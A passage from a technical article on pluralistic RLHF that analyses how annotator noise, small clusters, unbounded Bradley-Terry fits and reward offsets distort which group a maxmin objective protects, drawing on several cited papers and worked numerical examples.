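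No threshold keeps both errors low. The weighted rule misplaces the fewest people overall, 4.4 compared with 16.3 without weights, but putting all 100 annotators in one cluster would misplace only the five in the smaller group. A rule that minimises total error therefore comes close to ignoring a group this small.

Hard assignment can eliminate the small cluster entirely. If the procedure recalculates the shares by counting members after each pass, the small cluster's share drops from 5% to about 1%. The prior odds against membership are then 92 to 1, while five unanimous labels favor it by only 69 to 1, so the cluster is empty after the next pass. In the 80/20 population, the same procedure requires at least four of a person's five labels to favor the minority cluster. It settles on a cluster of 13, of whom about 11 are true minority members. The other nine minority members stay in the majority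 cluster.

Absorption is the worse error for a maxmin objective, because a group without its own reward model can't be the lowest-reward group that the objective protects. Contamination leaves most of the minority in a cluster that leans toward their preference, though it also protects people who don't share that preference. More labels per person reduce both errors. With 25 labels per person and weights for cluster size, absorption in the 95/5 population is 10% and contamination is 4%.

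### How noisy real labels are

The 70% in these examples is an assumption, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on how often people repeat a choice. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, with one answer written using personal information about them and the other written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

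If a person picks their usual side with probability $p$ each time, independently, their two choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A match rate of 68% then corresponds to $p = 0.80$, and 58.6% to $p = 0.71$. So 70% is about right for slight preferences in this study and too low for strong ones. The sample is small, and participants could answer that the two responses were about the same, so some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. The comparisons concerned the use of personal information, and preferences on moral or political questions may be either more stable or less stable.

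A single set of labels can't show how much disagreement comes from noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) has this problem with HateXplain, a dataset in which three people judged each post. When two call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the third may draw the line elsewhere or may have misread the post. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likewise says that distinguishing real variation from annotation error is an unsolved practical problem, and asks developers to release each annotator's labels instead of one combined label.

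*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting stance, and patterns of agreement between particular pairs of people. In its case study, the last two explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did, so we can't conclude that most disagreement is noise.

### Slips and inattention

An occasional slip affects one label and leaves the next one alone, so it averages out as labels accumulate. The calculations above assume noise of this kind. Inattention belongs to a person and affects all of their labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe it as partial coin-tossing. If a fully attentive person would choose the first response with probability $p$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

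$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

At $\eta = 0$ the user picks each label at random with equal probability, so more labels no longer help. With any odd number of labels and no weighting by cluster size, such a user is equally likely to land in either cluster. Ten such users add about five people to the minority cluster, as many as the true minority in the 95/5 population.

The formula also shows why attentiveness is hard to estimate. A fully attentive user who prefers the first response 60% of the time will choose it as often as a user who always prefers it but has an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li avoid this problem by taking the two responses from different language models, one stronger than the other. If experts have established how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, a user who prefers it less often is probably paying less attention, and the developer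 can drop that user's labels.

This works only if attentive users share roughly the same taste. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for everyone, and they suggest clustering users or accounting for their prompts when it isn't. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers and a minority dislikes them. A careful member of that minority might choose the weaker model 70% of the time. No attentiveness between 0 and 1 fits this behavior, so the best available estimate is 0, the value for someone who chooses at random, and the filter would remove the people a maxmin objective is meant to protect.

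### Answers without a settled preference

People also give attentive answers to questions on which they have no settled view. In a well-known study of public opinion, Philip Converse found in 1964 that many respondents gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain similar answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

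- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can reverse it.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when someone misreads a response.
- A genuine preference tends to last over time and across equivalent wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues first examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

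These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

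The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings from 100 people who each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. But one reactor prompt scored 15 points higher than the other on average, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between them. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

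### Does filtering inconsistent annotators change the result?

To compare whole annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}.$$

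A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of unstable or missing preferences. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators with ratios above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65.

If a high ratio does indicate noise, that noise skews permissive, and a clustering procedure could mistake careless raters for a permissive group. But a high ratio could also reflect careful judgment. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme often deserve different ratings. An annotator who judges each request by its severity will have a higher ratio than one who rates anything about self-harm as dangerous. The permissive half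 may therefore contain people who hold a considered view, and filtering them out would remove that view from the data.

The paper's abstract and main text report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives lower numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the low-inconsistency half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and draws from the high-inconsistency half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but the 11 changes came from keeping the high-inconsistency annotators and discarding the rest.

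Even 11.3% is hard to attribute to inconsistency alone, because PluriHarms favors borderline prompts by design, and a small change in the panel can change the verdict on those. The simulation also had no pool with a random half of the annotators, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

Screening annotators by background wouldn't identify the noisy ones either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of why some annotators were more inconsistent than others. Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and experience of online abuse predicted the harm ratings themselves, but these traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

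Consistent answers are also limited evidence of an annotator's values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own answers next week, and EM could correctly put them in different clusters, yet clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions can't detect this problem, and recommend asking annotators how they understood the criterion or comparing how groups respond to the same items.

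### Noise that many annotators share

Averaging different people's labels removes noise only if their errors don't all point the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if working conditions pushed many annotators in the same direction. They use "state" to mean an annotator's mood, attention and self-control during the work. For example, weeks of distressing material might make annotators favor responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance.

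In their model, a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in an altered state, which raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by $\delta$. The average preference then moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't restore the even split. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the favored response 0.12 points higher than the other.

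Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse a single reward model for everybody, in which the other 80% of labels dilute the shift. Clustering could undo the dilution. If a cluster contained only the affected raters, its reward model would be trained on the full shift, from 50% to 65%, and would give the response a lead of 0.62 points, about five times its lead under the single model. The cluster would also reappear under every random seed, because each run uses the same labels.

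Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent evidence. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is $\rho = 0.1$, the standard correction divides their number by $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. In this model, the correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its size.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't measure $f$ or $\delta$, and they note that the correlation among RLHF annotators has never been measured directly. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they don't claim that it has affected any particular language model. They propose tests of their hypothesis. If it is right, preferences should drift within work sessions, and raters on the same project should shift together after a policy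 change or a surge of disturbing material. Labels that stay stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions would count against it. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content, but it requires records that only the companies hold.

### When opposite values look like bad work

Research on crowdsourcing often deals with unreliable annotators by estimating how competent each one is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this jointly with the rewards. In their model, worker $s$ prefers item $w$ to item $l$ with probability

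$$\sigma\big(\beta_s (r_w - r_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is a reward function common to all workers and $\beta_s$ is the worker's competence, between −1 and 1. A worker with $\beta_s = 1$ follows the rewards, one with $\beta_s = 0$ answers at random, and one with $\beta_s = -1$ systematically reverses them.

Changing the sign of both the competence and the rewards leaves their product unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. A worker who reverses the common rewards $r$ therefore makes each choice with the same probability as a perfectly competent worker whose own rewards are $-r$. An annotator who consistently prefers blunt answers where others prefer tactful ones could be a saboteur, someone who has misread the scale, or someone who likes bluntness. The labels on those questions are equally probable in all three cases.

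In Crowd-BT, a reliability model that Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, each worker chooses according to the rewards $r$ with probability $\beta_s$ and according to $-r$ otherwise, so a competence $\beta_s$ of one half now means random answers. Shejole and colleagues observe that this is a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models with opposite rewards. A clustering method could fit the same two reward functions and treat them as belonging to two groups.

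A maxmin method might protect the minority who prefer blunt answers, whereas a reliability model gives them negative competence and so treats each of their votes for a blunt answer as evidence that the tactful one is better. Careless raters can end up in the same position by chance. A rater who tosses a coin for each of five labels has a 19% chance of going against the majority on at least four.

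The symmetry extends to the whole population. If every competence and every reward changes sign, the fit is equally good but the ranking of the items is reversed. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards and add a prior that pulls competences towards zero, but neither step favors one sign over the other. They start every worker at a competence of 0.8, which assumes that workers are broadly reliable, and learn the exceptions from the data. When they tried other starting values, $\beta$ and $-\beta$ gave identical performance, which they attribute to the symmetry. But the symmetry guarantees only an equally good fit. Equal ranking accuracy also requires a way to decide which end of the ranking is the top.

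A positive start is reasonable when most workers are competent and the question has a right answer. One of the paper's datasets contains 250,249 judgments about which of two people in photographs is older. Their real ages are known, so a worker who usually picks the younger person is usually wrong, whatever their reasons. In a disagreement over values, the same start treats the majority's preference as the standard of competence.

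Questions with known answers break the symmetry without relying on the majority. Crowdsourcing platforms call them gold questions and use them to check workers before or during a task. Contested preference questions have no correct answer, but the data can also include comparisons on which every value group should agree, such as a relevant reply against one that only repeats the prompt. A single competence multiplies all of a worker's reward differences, so someone who reverses everything will fail these comparisons too, while someone with opposite values will pass them and differ only on the contested ones.

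Suppose each annotator answers ten such control questions, and attentive annotators have a 90% chance of getting each one right. A pass mark of eight admits 93% of attentive annotators, whichever values they hold, and 5% of those who answer by coin toss. It almost never admits someone who reverses every answer. The check works only if the controls are neutral between the groups, and it can't catch a person who answers them carefully and then rushes through the difficult comparisons.

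## Reward estimates from small clusters

A cluster with few labels can get a poor reward model even when every annotator in it belongs there. The maxmin objective optimizes the policy for estimated reward, so it also optimizes for any errors in the estimate.

### How the error depends on the number of labels

A standard bound on this error comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), and Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to each group separately. It assumes a linear reward, $r_u(x,y) = \theta_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$, with the features $\phi$ usually taken from the final layer of a frozen language model. If $\theta_u^\star$ are group $u$'s true weights on those features and $\hat\theta_u$ the fitted ones, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

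$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u^\star\|_{\Sigma_u + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u} + \lambda B^2}.$$

The terms on the right are:

- $N_u$ is the number of labels from the group.
- $d$ is the number of features. More features mean more weights to estimate from the same labels.
- $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. It matters little when $d$ is large, since $\log(1/\delta)$ is only 3 for a 5% chance.
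- $B$ is a cap on the length of the weight vector, which the theory assumes in advance.
- $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the cap allows. When one response is far better, nearly everyone picks it, and the labels barely show how much better it is. Raising the largest reward from 2 to 4 points makes $\gamma$ about six times smaller.
- $\lambda$ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses, and $C$ is a constant that the theory leaves unspecified.

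With $\lambda = 1/N_u$, the whole bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, so a group needs four times as many labels to halve its bound. If the minority provides 1% of 10,000 labels, its bound is about ten times the majority's, and if it provides 20%, its bound is twice the majority's.

The square of the left side of the formula is the average squared error in the predicted reward gap across the pairs that the group labelled, plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the error vector. The first term doesn't measure error in directions in which those pairs never differed. With $\lambda = 1/N_u$, the bound on the error in such a direction doesn't shrink as the group labels more pairs of the same kind.

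Suppose in one pair out of fifty, one answer cites sources and the other doesn't. A cluster with 20 labels has a 67% chance of containing no such pair, and a cluster with 100 labels has a 13% chance. A reward model trained without such pairs will still give citations some weight, based on its starting values or on other features that happened to go along with citations. The policy may then write many citations or none, without any evidence of what the cluster's annotators want.

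The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. But Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat the square-root rate for the resulting policy's shortfall on every problem of this kind. They also construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring one falls at least 0.1 short of the best on average, however many labels there are. If the policy is more cautious and first lowers the scores of responses that the labels cover poorly, its shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The KL penalty in the maxmin objective provides some of this caution, but its strength is the same whether the protected cluster has 100 labels or 10,000.

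### Experiments with known groups

Mukherjee and colleagues took each annotator's group as given, so their experiments contain no misplaced annotators. They varied the minority's share and compared MaxMin-RLHF with their own method, which learns part of the reward model from all annotators' labels.

The first task used IMDb film reviews and GPT-2, but with different preferences from the original experiment. The majority wanted brevity. The minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity, so both groups valued brevity. The second task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to long explanations in a Socratic style.

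The table gives the average score of the policy's responses on the minority's true preferences. The last row is for a maxmin policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority's share | IMDb, MaxMin-RLHF | IMDb, shared representation | GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF | GSM8K, shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
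| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

As the theory suggests, MaxMin-RLHF's score on IMDb falls steadily as the minority shrinks, and even with a 20% minority it is well below the score reached with the true rewards. However, the shortfall grows more slowly than the bound. When the minority shrinks from 20% to 1%, the bound grows by a factor of about 4.5, while the shortfall grows by a factor of 1.6, from 0.135 to 0.218.

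The majority's scores help explain what went wrong. On this task they measure only brevity, and at a 1% minority they were 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.693 with the shared representation. If the minority's score includes the same measure, brevity accounts for 0.074 of the 0.097 points by which the shared representation improved that score. In that case, most of the minority's loss was in brevity, a preference the majority's labels already showed. One explanation is that training mostly followed the minority's reward model, which had learned little about brevity from so few labels. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report which group had the lowest estimated reward during training, so this is a guess.

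Too little training may also have contributed. The IMDb reward models made five passes through their labels in batches of 512. If each of the 25,000 training reviews supplied one pair, a 1% minority had 250 labels, less than one batch. A reward model trained only on those labels would have received five updates, against about 240 for the majority's. Some of the apparent effect of having few labels could therefore be due to stopping early, and more passes through the same labels might have reduced it.

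### The uneven GSM8K scores

On GSM8K, the minority did worse at 5% and 10% than at 1%, and slightly better at 15% than at 20%. MaxMin-RLHF did better than the shared representation at both 15% and 20%. A square-root law alone can't explain this pattern.

The scores may vary a good deal between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used for each score, either in their 2025 paper or in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They give margins of 0.002 to 0.004 for the GSM8K scores but don't define them. Margins this small could reflect only variation among the test problems, in which case they would leave out variation between runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a standard error of 0.003 would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.11 between problems, which is plausible for scores of this kind.

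With a 5% minority, MaxMin-RLHF gave the majority its highest score at any share, 0.687, and gave the minority its lowest. With a 1% minority, the majority got its lowest score, 0.405. The two groups wanted nearly opposite styles, so the 5% policy may have mostly served the majority and the 1% policy may have favored the minority. If so, the protected group changed even though everyone's group was known. With one reported figure per share, we can't tell whether the minority's size caused the change or whether a second seed would have reversed it.

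A third task, on conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset, shows no clear effect of minority size. The minority wanted only helpfulness, while the majority cared mostly about harmlessness. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scored −0.038 at a 1% share and −0.057 at 10%, each with a margin of 0.024. It scored 0.032 under the policy trained on true rewards. Of the three tasks, only IMDb shows the minority's score falling steadily as its share falls. The theoretical case for worse estimates in small clusters is stronger than the evidence from these experiments, and repeating the GSM8K runs with several seeds would be the obvious next step.

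### When the labels can be fitted perfectly

The error bound assumes a cap on the weights. Without one, a small cluster's reward estimates can grow without limit.

Take three labels from one cluster, whose members preferred response A to B, B to C, and A to C. Let the rewards be $s$, 0 and $-s$, where $s$ sets the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of all three labels is $\sigma(s)^2\,\sigma(2s)$:

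| $s$ | Lead of A over C | Probability of the three labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.762 | 0.272 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Every increase in the scale $s$ improves the fit, so no finite value is best. The labels establish the order of the three responses but not how strongly the cluster prefers one to another. If the third label had been C over A, the best fit would have given all three responses the same reward.

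Lester Ford published the general rule in 1957. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) states it in terms of players: a finite estimate requires that, however the players are divided into two sets, someone in the second set has beaten someone in the first. In the example, nothing has beaten A, so the condition fails.

Reward models with many features can fail in the same way even when some labels are mistakes. If a cluster has fewer labels than the model has features, and the feature differences between its labelled pairs are linearly independent, some set of weights will reproduce every label, including the mistakes. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses the term complete separation for data that can be ordered without error like this. The HH experiment drew on 10,000 prompts, so a 1% minority would have had about 100 labels, while the reward model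 used the 1,280 features of GPT-2 large's frozen final layer.

A larger cluster is more likely to contain the contradictory labels that keep the scale finite. If people choose their preferred side of a question nine times in ten, which corresponds to a true lead of 2.2 points, three labels on that question are unanimous 73% of the time, ten labels 35% and fifty labels 0.5%. The unrestricted estimate of the lead is infinite whenever the labels are unanimous.

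### What sets the scale instead

In practice something always stops the growth. One possibility is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared rewards to the loss. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) explains its purpose as letting the data show that one player is stronger without letting a finite sample produce an infinite gap. In the three-label example, suppose the penalty is $c/2$ times the sum of the squared rewards. The best scale then satisfies

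$$c\,s = \sigma(-s) + \sigma(-2s).$$

A leads C by 1.2 points with $c = 1$, by 3.5 with $c = 0.1$, and by 6.8 with $c = 0.01$, even though the labels are identical in all three cases. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the smallest lead multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than C by about 3, and the largest by nearly 900.

Another approach, described in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), uses a prior equivalent to giving every item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. If the fictitious opponent has a reward of zero, this prior puts A 1.8 points ahead of C. It adds two comparisons per response however many real labels a cluster has, so it shrinks the rewards of a cluster with three labels much more than those of a cluster with thousands, where the addition is negligible.

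With early stopping, the stopping point also sets the scale of the rewards, and so how strong the cluster's preference appears to be. If the three rewards start at zero and are updated directly with gradient steps of size 0.1, A's lead reaches 2 points after about 16 steps, 4 after about 60 and 6 after about 190. A cluster with few labels also gets fewer updates per pass, as in the IMDb experiment, so its rewards can come out too small as easily as too large. Their scale also affects whether the cluster has the lowest average reward.

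The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities drifting towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a term to the training objective to restrain the drift.

### The right minority and the wrong response

A perfect fit also gives a single mistaken label great influence. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That one comparison favors the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. The fitted gap between them is infinite either way, so 27% of the time the reward model ranks the third response infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on that model converges to the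 third response.

One remedy is to gradually replace the recorded labels with the reward model's own predictions during training. Pairs with many comparisons keep their influence, while pairs with very few have almost none. This removes the infinite gap in estimated reward, but it would have a drawback in a minority cluster, where a rare comparison may be the only evidence on a question that matters to its members.

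Those 1,001 labels could come from a minority cluster with no misplaced members, and the maxmin objective could be correct in treating that cluster as the worst off. In 27% of cases, the objective would still train the policy towards a response that the cluster's members value less than the one they chose most often.

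## How the minimum selects a cluster

Even if every annotator is in the right cluster and each reward model predicts its cluster's choices perfectly, the labels don't determine which cluster has the lowest reward. A reward model learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, but a maxmin objective compares reward levels across clusters, and many different levels fit the same differences.

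### Reward offsets

Two responses and two clusters are enough to show the problem. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy writes response A rather than response B. Cluster 1 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, so its members prefer A 88% of the time. Cluster 2 gives A a reward of −0.2 and B a reward of 0.2, so its members prefer B 60% of the time. Their average rewards under the policy are

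$$J_1(p) = 2p - 1, \qquad J_2(p) = 0.2 - 0.4p.$$

Without a KL penalty, the lower of these two averages is highest at $p = 0.50$, where they are equal. Raising $p$ would reduce cluster 2's average, and lowering it would reduce cluster 1's.

Adding 0.5 to both of cluster 2's rewards leaves the difference between A and B at 0.4, so every predicted preference stays the same, but the averages now meet at $p = 0.71$. Subtracting 0.5 instead gives $p = 0.29$. An offset of $c$ gives $p = 0.5 + c/2.4$, so offsets between −1.2 and 1.2 can produce any policy.

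With many prompts, each cluster has a separate offset for every prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. The minimum depends on the average of these offsets. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out the same ambiguity in a related problem, where training maximises one group's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a fixed floor. Adding an amount $b(x)$ to the protected group's rewards changes no preference but can change whether a policy meets the floor.

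Knowing how strongly each cluster prefers one response to another doesn't show which cluster is worst off. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every annotator a utility of 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. An egalitarian would choose the equal response. But if the second half's utilities were 12 and 11 instead of 2 and 1, those annotators would make the same choices, and the first half would be worse off under either response. An egalitarian would then choose the unequal one. Halpern and colleagues suggest that richer data, such as the time people take to choose, could reveal the intensity of preferences. But intensity is a difference in utility between two responses, so it doesn't determine how high either utility is.

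### What sets the level in practice

If a reward model has a constant term, the preference loss does not depend on it, so the term stays at its starting value or moves to wherever a regularizer pulls it. A linear model without a constant term looks safer. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preferences determine each group's reward only up to a constant, and argue that linear rewards make comparisons between groups "well defined".

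The reward model gives each cluster a definite reward level, but that level depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose one feature is 1 for A and −1 for B, and cluster 1 gives it a weight of 1 and cluster 2 a weight of −0.2. Cluster 1's rewards are then 1 for A and −1 for B, and cluster 2's are −0.2 and 0.2. If we move the zero so that the feature is 2 for A and 0 for B, the weights and the predicted preferences don't change, but the maxmin policy never writes A. If the feature is instead 0 for A and −2 for B, the policy always writes A.

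Reward levels can look arbitrary with real labels, as in Latham and Moharrami's experiment. They fitted one linear reward to safety labels and another to helpfulness labels. Under their reference policy, the average reward was −1.90 for safety and −0.89 for helpfulness. A maxmin objective would have treated safety as worse off, although a different zero for the text features could have reversed the order. Latham and Moharrami set their helpfulness floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated score to the best score the available responses allowed, and they note that this floor isn't an externally calibrated standard of welfare.

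One remedy is to compare gains over the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_u]$, instead of reward levels. The offset appears in both terms and cancels. As Latham and Moharrami say of their own version, this is a different requirement from an absolute floor, and it makes the reference policy the standard of fairness. In the two-response example, any move away from the reference lowers one cluster's reward, so maximising the smallest gain always returns the reference policy. If the reference produces A 80% of the time, so does the result. With more responses to choose from, some changes may benefit both clusters, but the objective does not require a cluster that the reference serves badly to catch up.

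### Protective weights

At $p = 0.50$ the two clusters have the same average reward, so neither is uniquely the worst off. A small increase in $p$ raises cluster 1's average five times as fast as it lowers cluster 2's, so with plain gradient steps and a fixed learning rate, one update for cluster 1 undoes five for cluster 2. Since the algorithm always trains for whichever cluster is lowest, it would settle into about one update for cluster 1 to every five for cluster 2.

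These shares are the protective weights. To derive them, replace the minimum with a weighted average, $\lambda_1 J_1 + \lambda_2 J_2$, whose weights sum to one. At the solution, a small change in $p$ can't improve this average, so its slope must be zero:

$$2\lambda_1 - 0.4\lambda_2 = 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1,$$

which gives $\lambda_1 = 1/6$ and $\lambda_2 = 5/6$. The cluster with the flatter reward, where less is at stake according to its own reward model, gets most of the weight.

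The weights set the rate at which the objective trades one cluster's reward against the other's. Suppose 1% of prompts raise a different question, on which cluster 1 prefers response C by one point and cluster 2 prefers response D by one point. The weighted average puts D ahead by $5/6 - 1/6 = 0.67$ points, so the policy always writes D. In return, $p$ rises in cluster 1's favor from 0.500 to 0.504 on the other 99% of prompts. If the clusters' rewards had been equally steep on the main question, their weights would have been equal and C and D would have tied.

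A KL penalty makes the weights depend on the offset too. With the penalty, the maxmin policy has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_u \lambda_u r_u(x,y)\Big).$$

Latham and Moharrami derive a policy of the same form for their problem, with a multiplier on the protected group's reward that their algorithm raises while the group is below its floor. In the example, suppose the reference produces A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$. Without an offset, cluster 2's weight is still 0.83. If we add 0.5 to its rewards, $p$ is 0.71 as before, but cluster 2's weight falls to 0.46, because moving the policy that far from the reference takes more weight on cluster 1. If we subtract 0.5, cluster 2 gets all the weight and $p$ stops at 0.40, because lowering it further would increase the penalty by more than it increases cluster 2's reward. With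 $\beta = 0.1$, cluster 2's weight stays between 0.80 and 0.87 in all three cases.

A cluster can have a high protective weight without any other cluster giving something up. If cluster 2 agrees with cluster 1 but has a reward of 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, the maxmin policy without a penalty always writes A. Cluster 2 gets all the weight because its average reward is lower, 0.2 against 1, but cluster 1 loses nothing because it prefers the same policy.

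How much cluster 1 loses from training for cluster 2 depends on the penalty weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, training for cluster 1 alone would make the policy write A 88% of the time. Training for cluster 2 makes it write A only 60% of the time, and cluster 1's average reward falls from 0.76 to 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, training for cluster 2 makes the policy write A 98% of the time, and cluster 1 loses very little.

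### Mild preferences and noisy labels

Cluster 2's members choose B 60% of the time. Perhaps they have a mild preference for B. But they might equally hold a view as strong as cluster 1's, choosing B 88% of the time, with some of their labels recorded the wrong way round. If a fraction $f$ of the labels are flipped, B wins with probability

$$0.88(1-f) + 0.12f,$$

which equals 0.60 when $f$ is about 0.37. Replacing 74% of the labels with coin tosses would have the same effect. So would contamination of 37%, since cluster 1's members prefer A exactly as strongly as these members would prefer B. The simulated 80/20 population with five labels per person had a minority cluster with contamination of 44%, so this isn't an extreme case.

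The labels on this one question aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the protective weights depend on which is true. With a strong preference for B, cluster 2 would have rewards of −1 and 1, and each cluster would get half the weight. Noise flattens the estimated reward and raises cluster 2's weight to 5/6. A cluster of annotators who choose almost at random, with B ahead by 51% to 49%, would get 98% of the weight. The maxmin objective can therefore give most of its protection to the cluster whose labels contain the least information. Stopping the reward model's training early can have the same effect.

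Even without noise, a 60/40 split needn't mean that the members care little about the choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that how often people choose an improvement can badly misrepresent how much it matters. For example, nearly everyone might prefer a reply with a spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone might prefer one with a dangerous drug-dose error removed. The Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. The paper also reports that Bradley-Terry rewards poorly predicted annotators' direct ratings of importance.

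Putting every cluster's rewards on a common scale would remove this dependence. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) does something similar for personalization, normalizing a user's rewards against the past rewards of that user's cluster. If a maxmin method subtracted each cluster's mean and divided by its standard deviation, using a history with equal numbers of A and B, the rewards in the example would become 1 and −1 for cluster 1 and −1 and 1 for cluster 2. This would remove both the offset and the difference in scale, and the clusters would get equal weights. But this is a convention about how to compare people, and the labels can't show that it is right. Normalizing would give the cluster with a 51/49 split the same scale as a cluster with a strong and consistent view.

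### Does the lowest-reward group have the highest entropy?

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way of identifying the worst-off group that seems to avoid comparing levels. For each group they define a Gibbs distribution,

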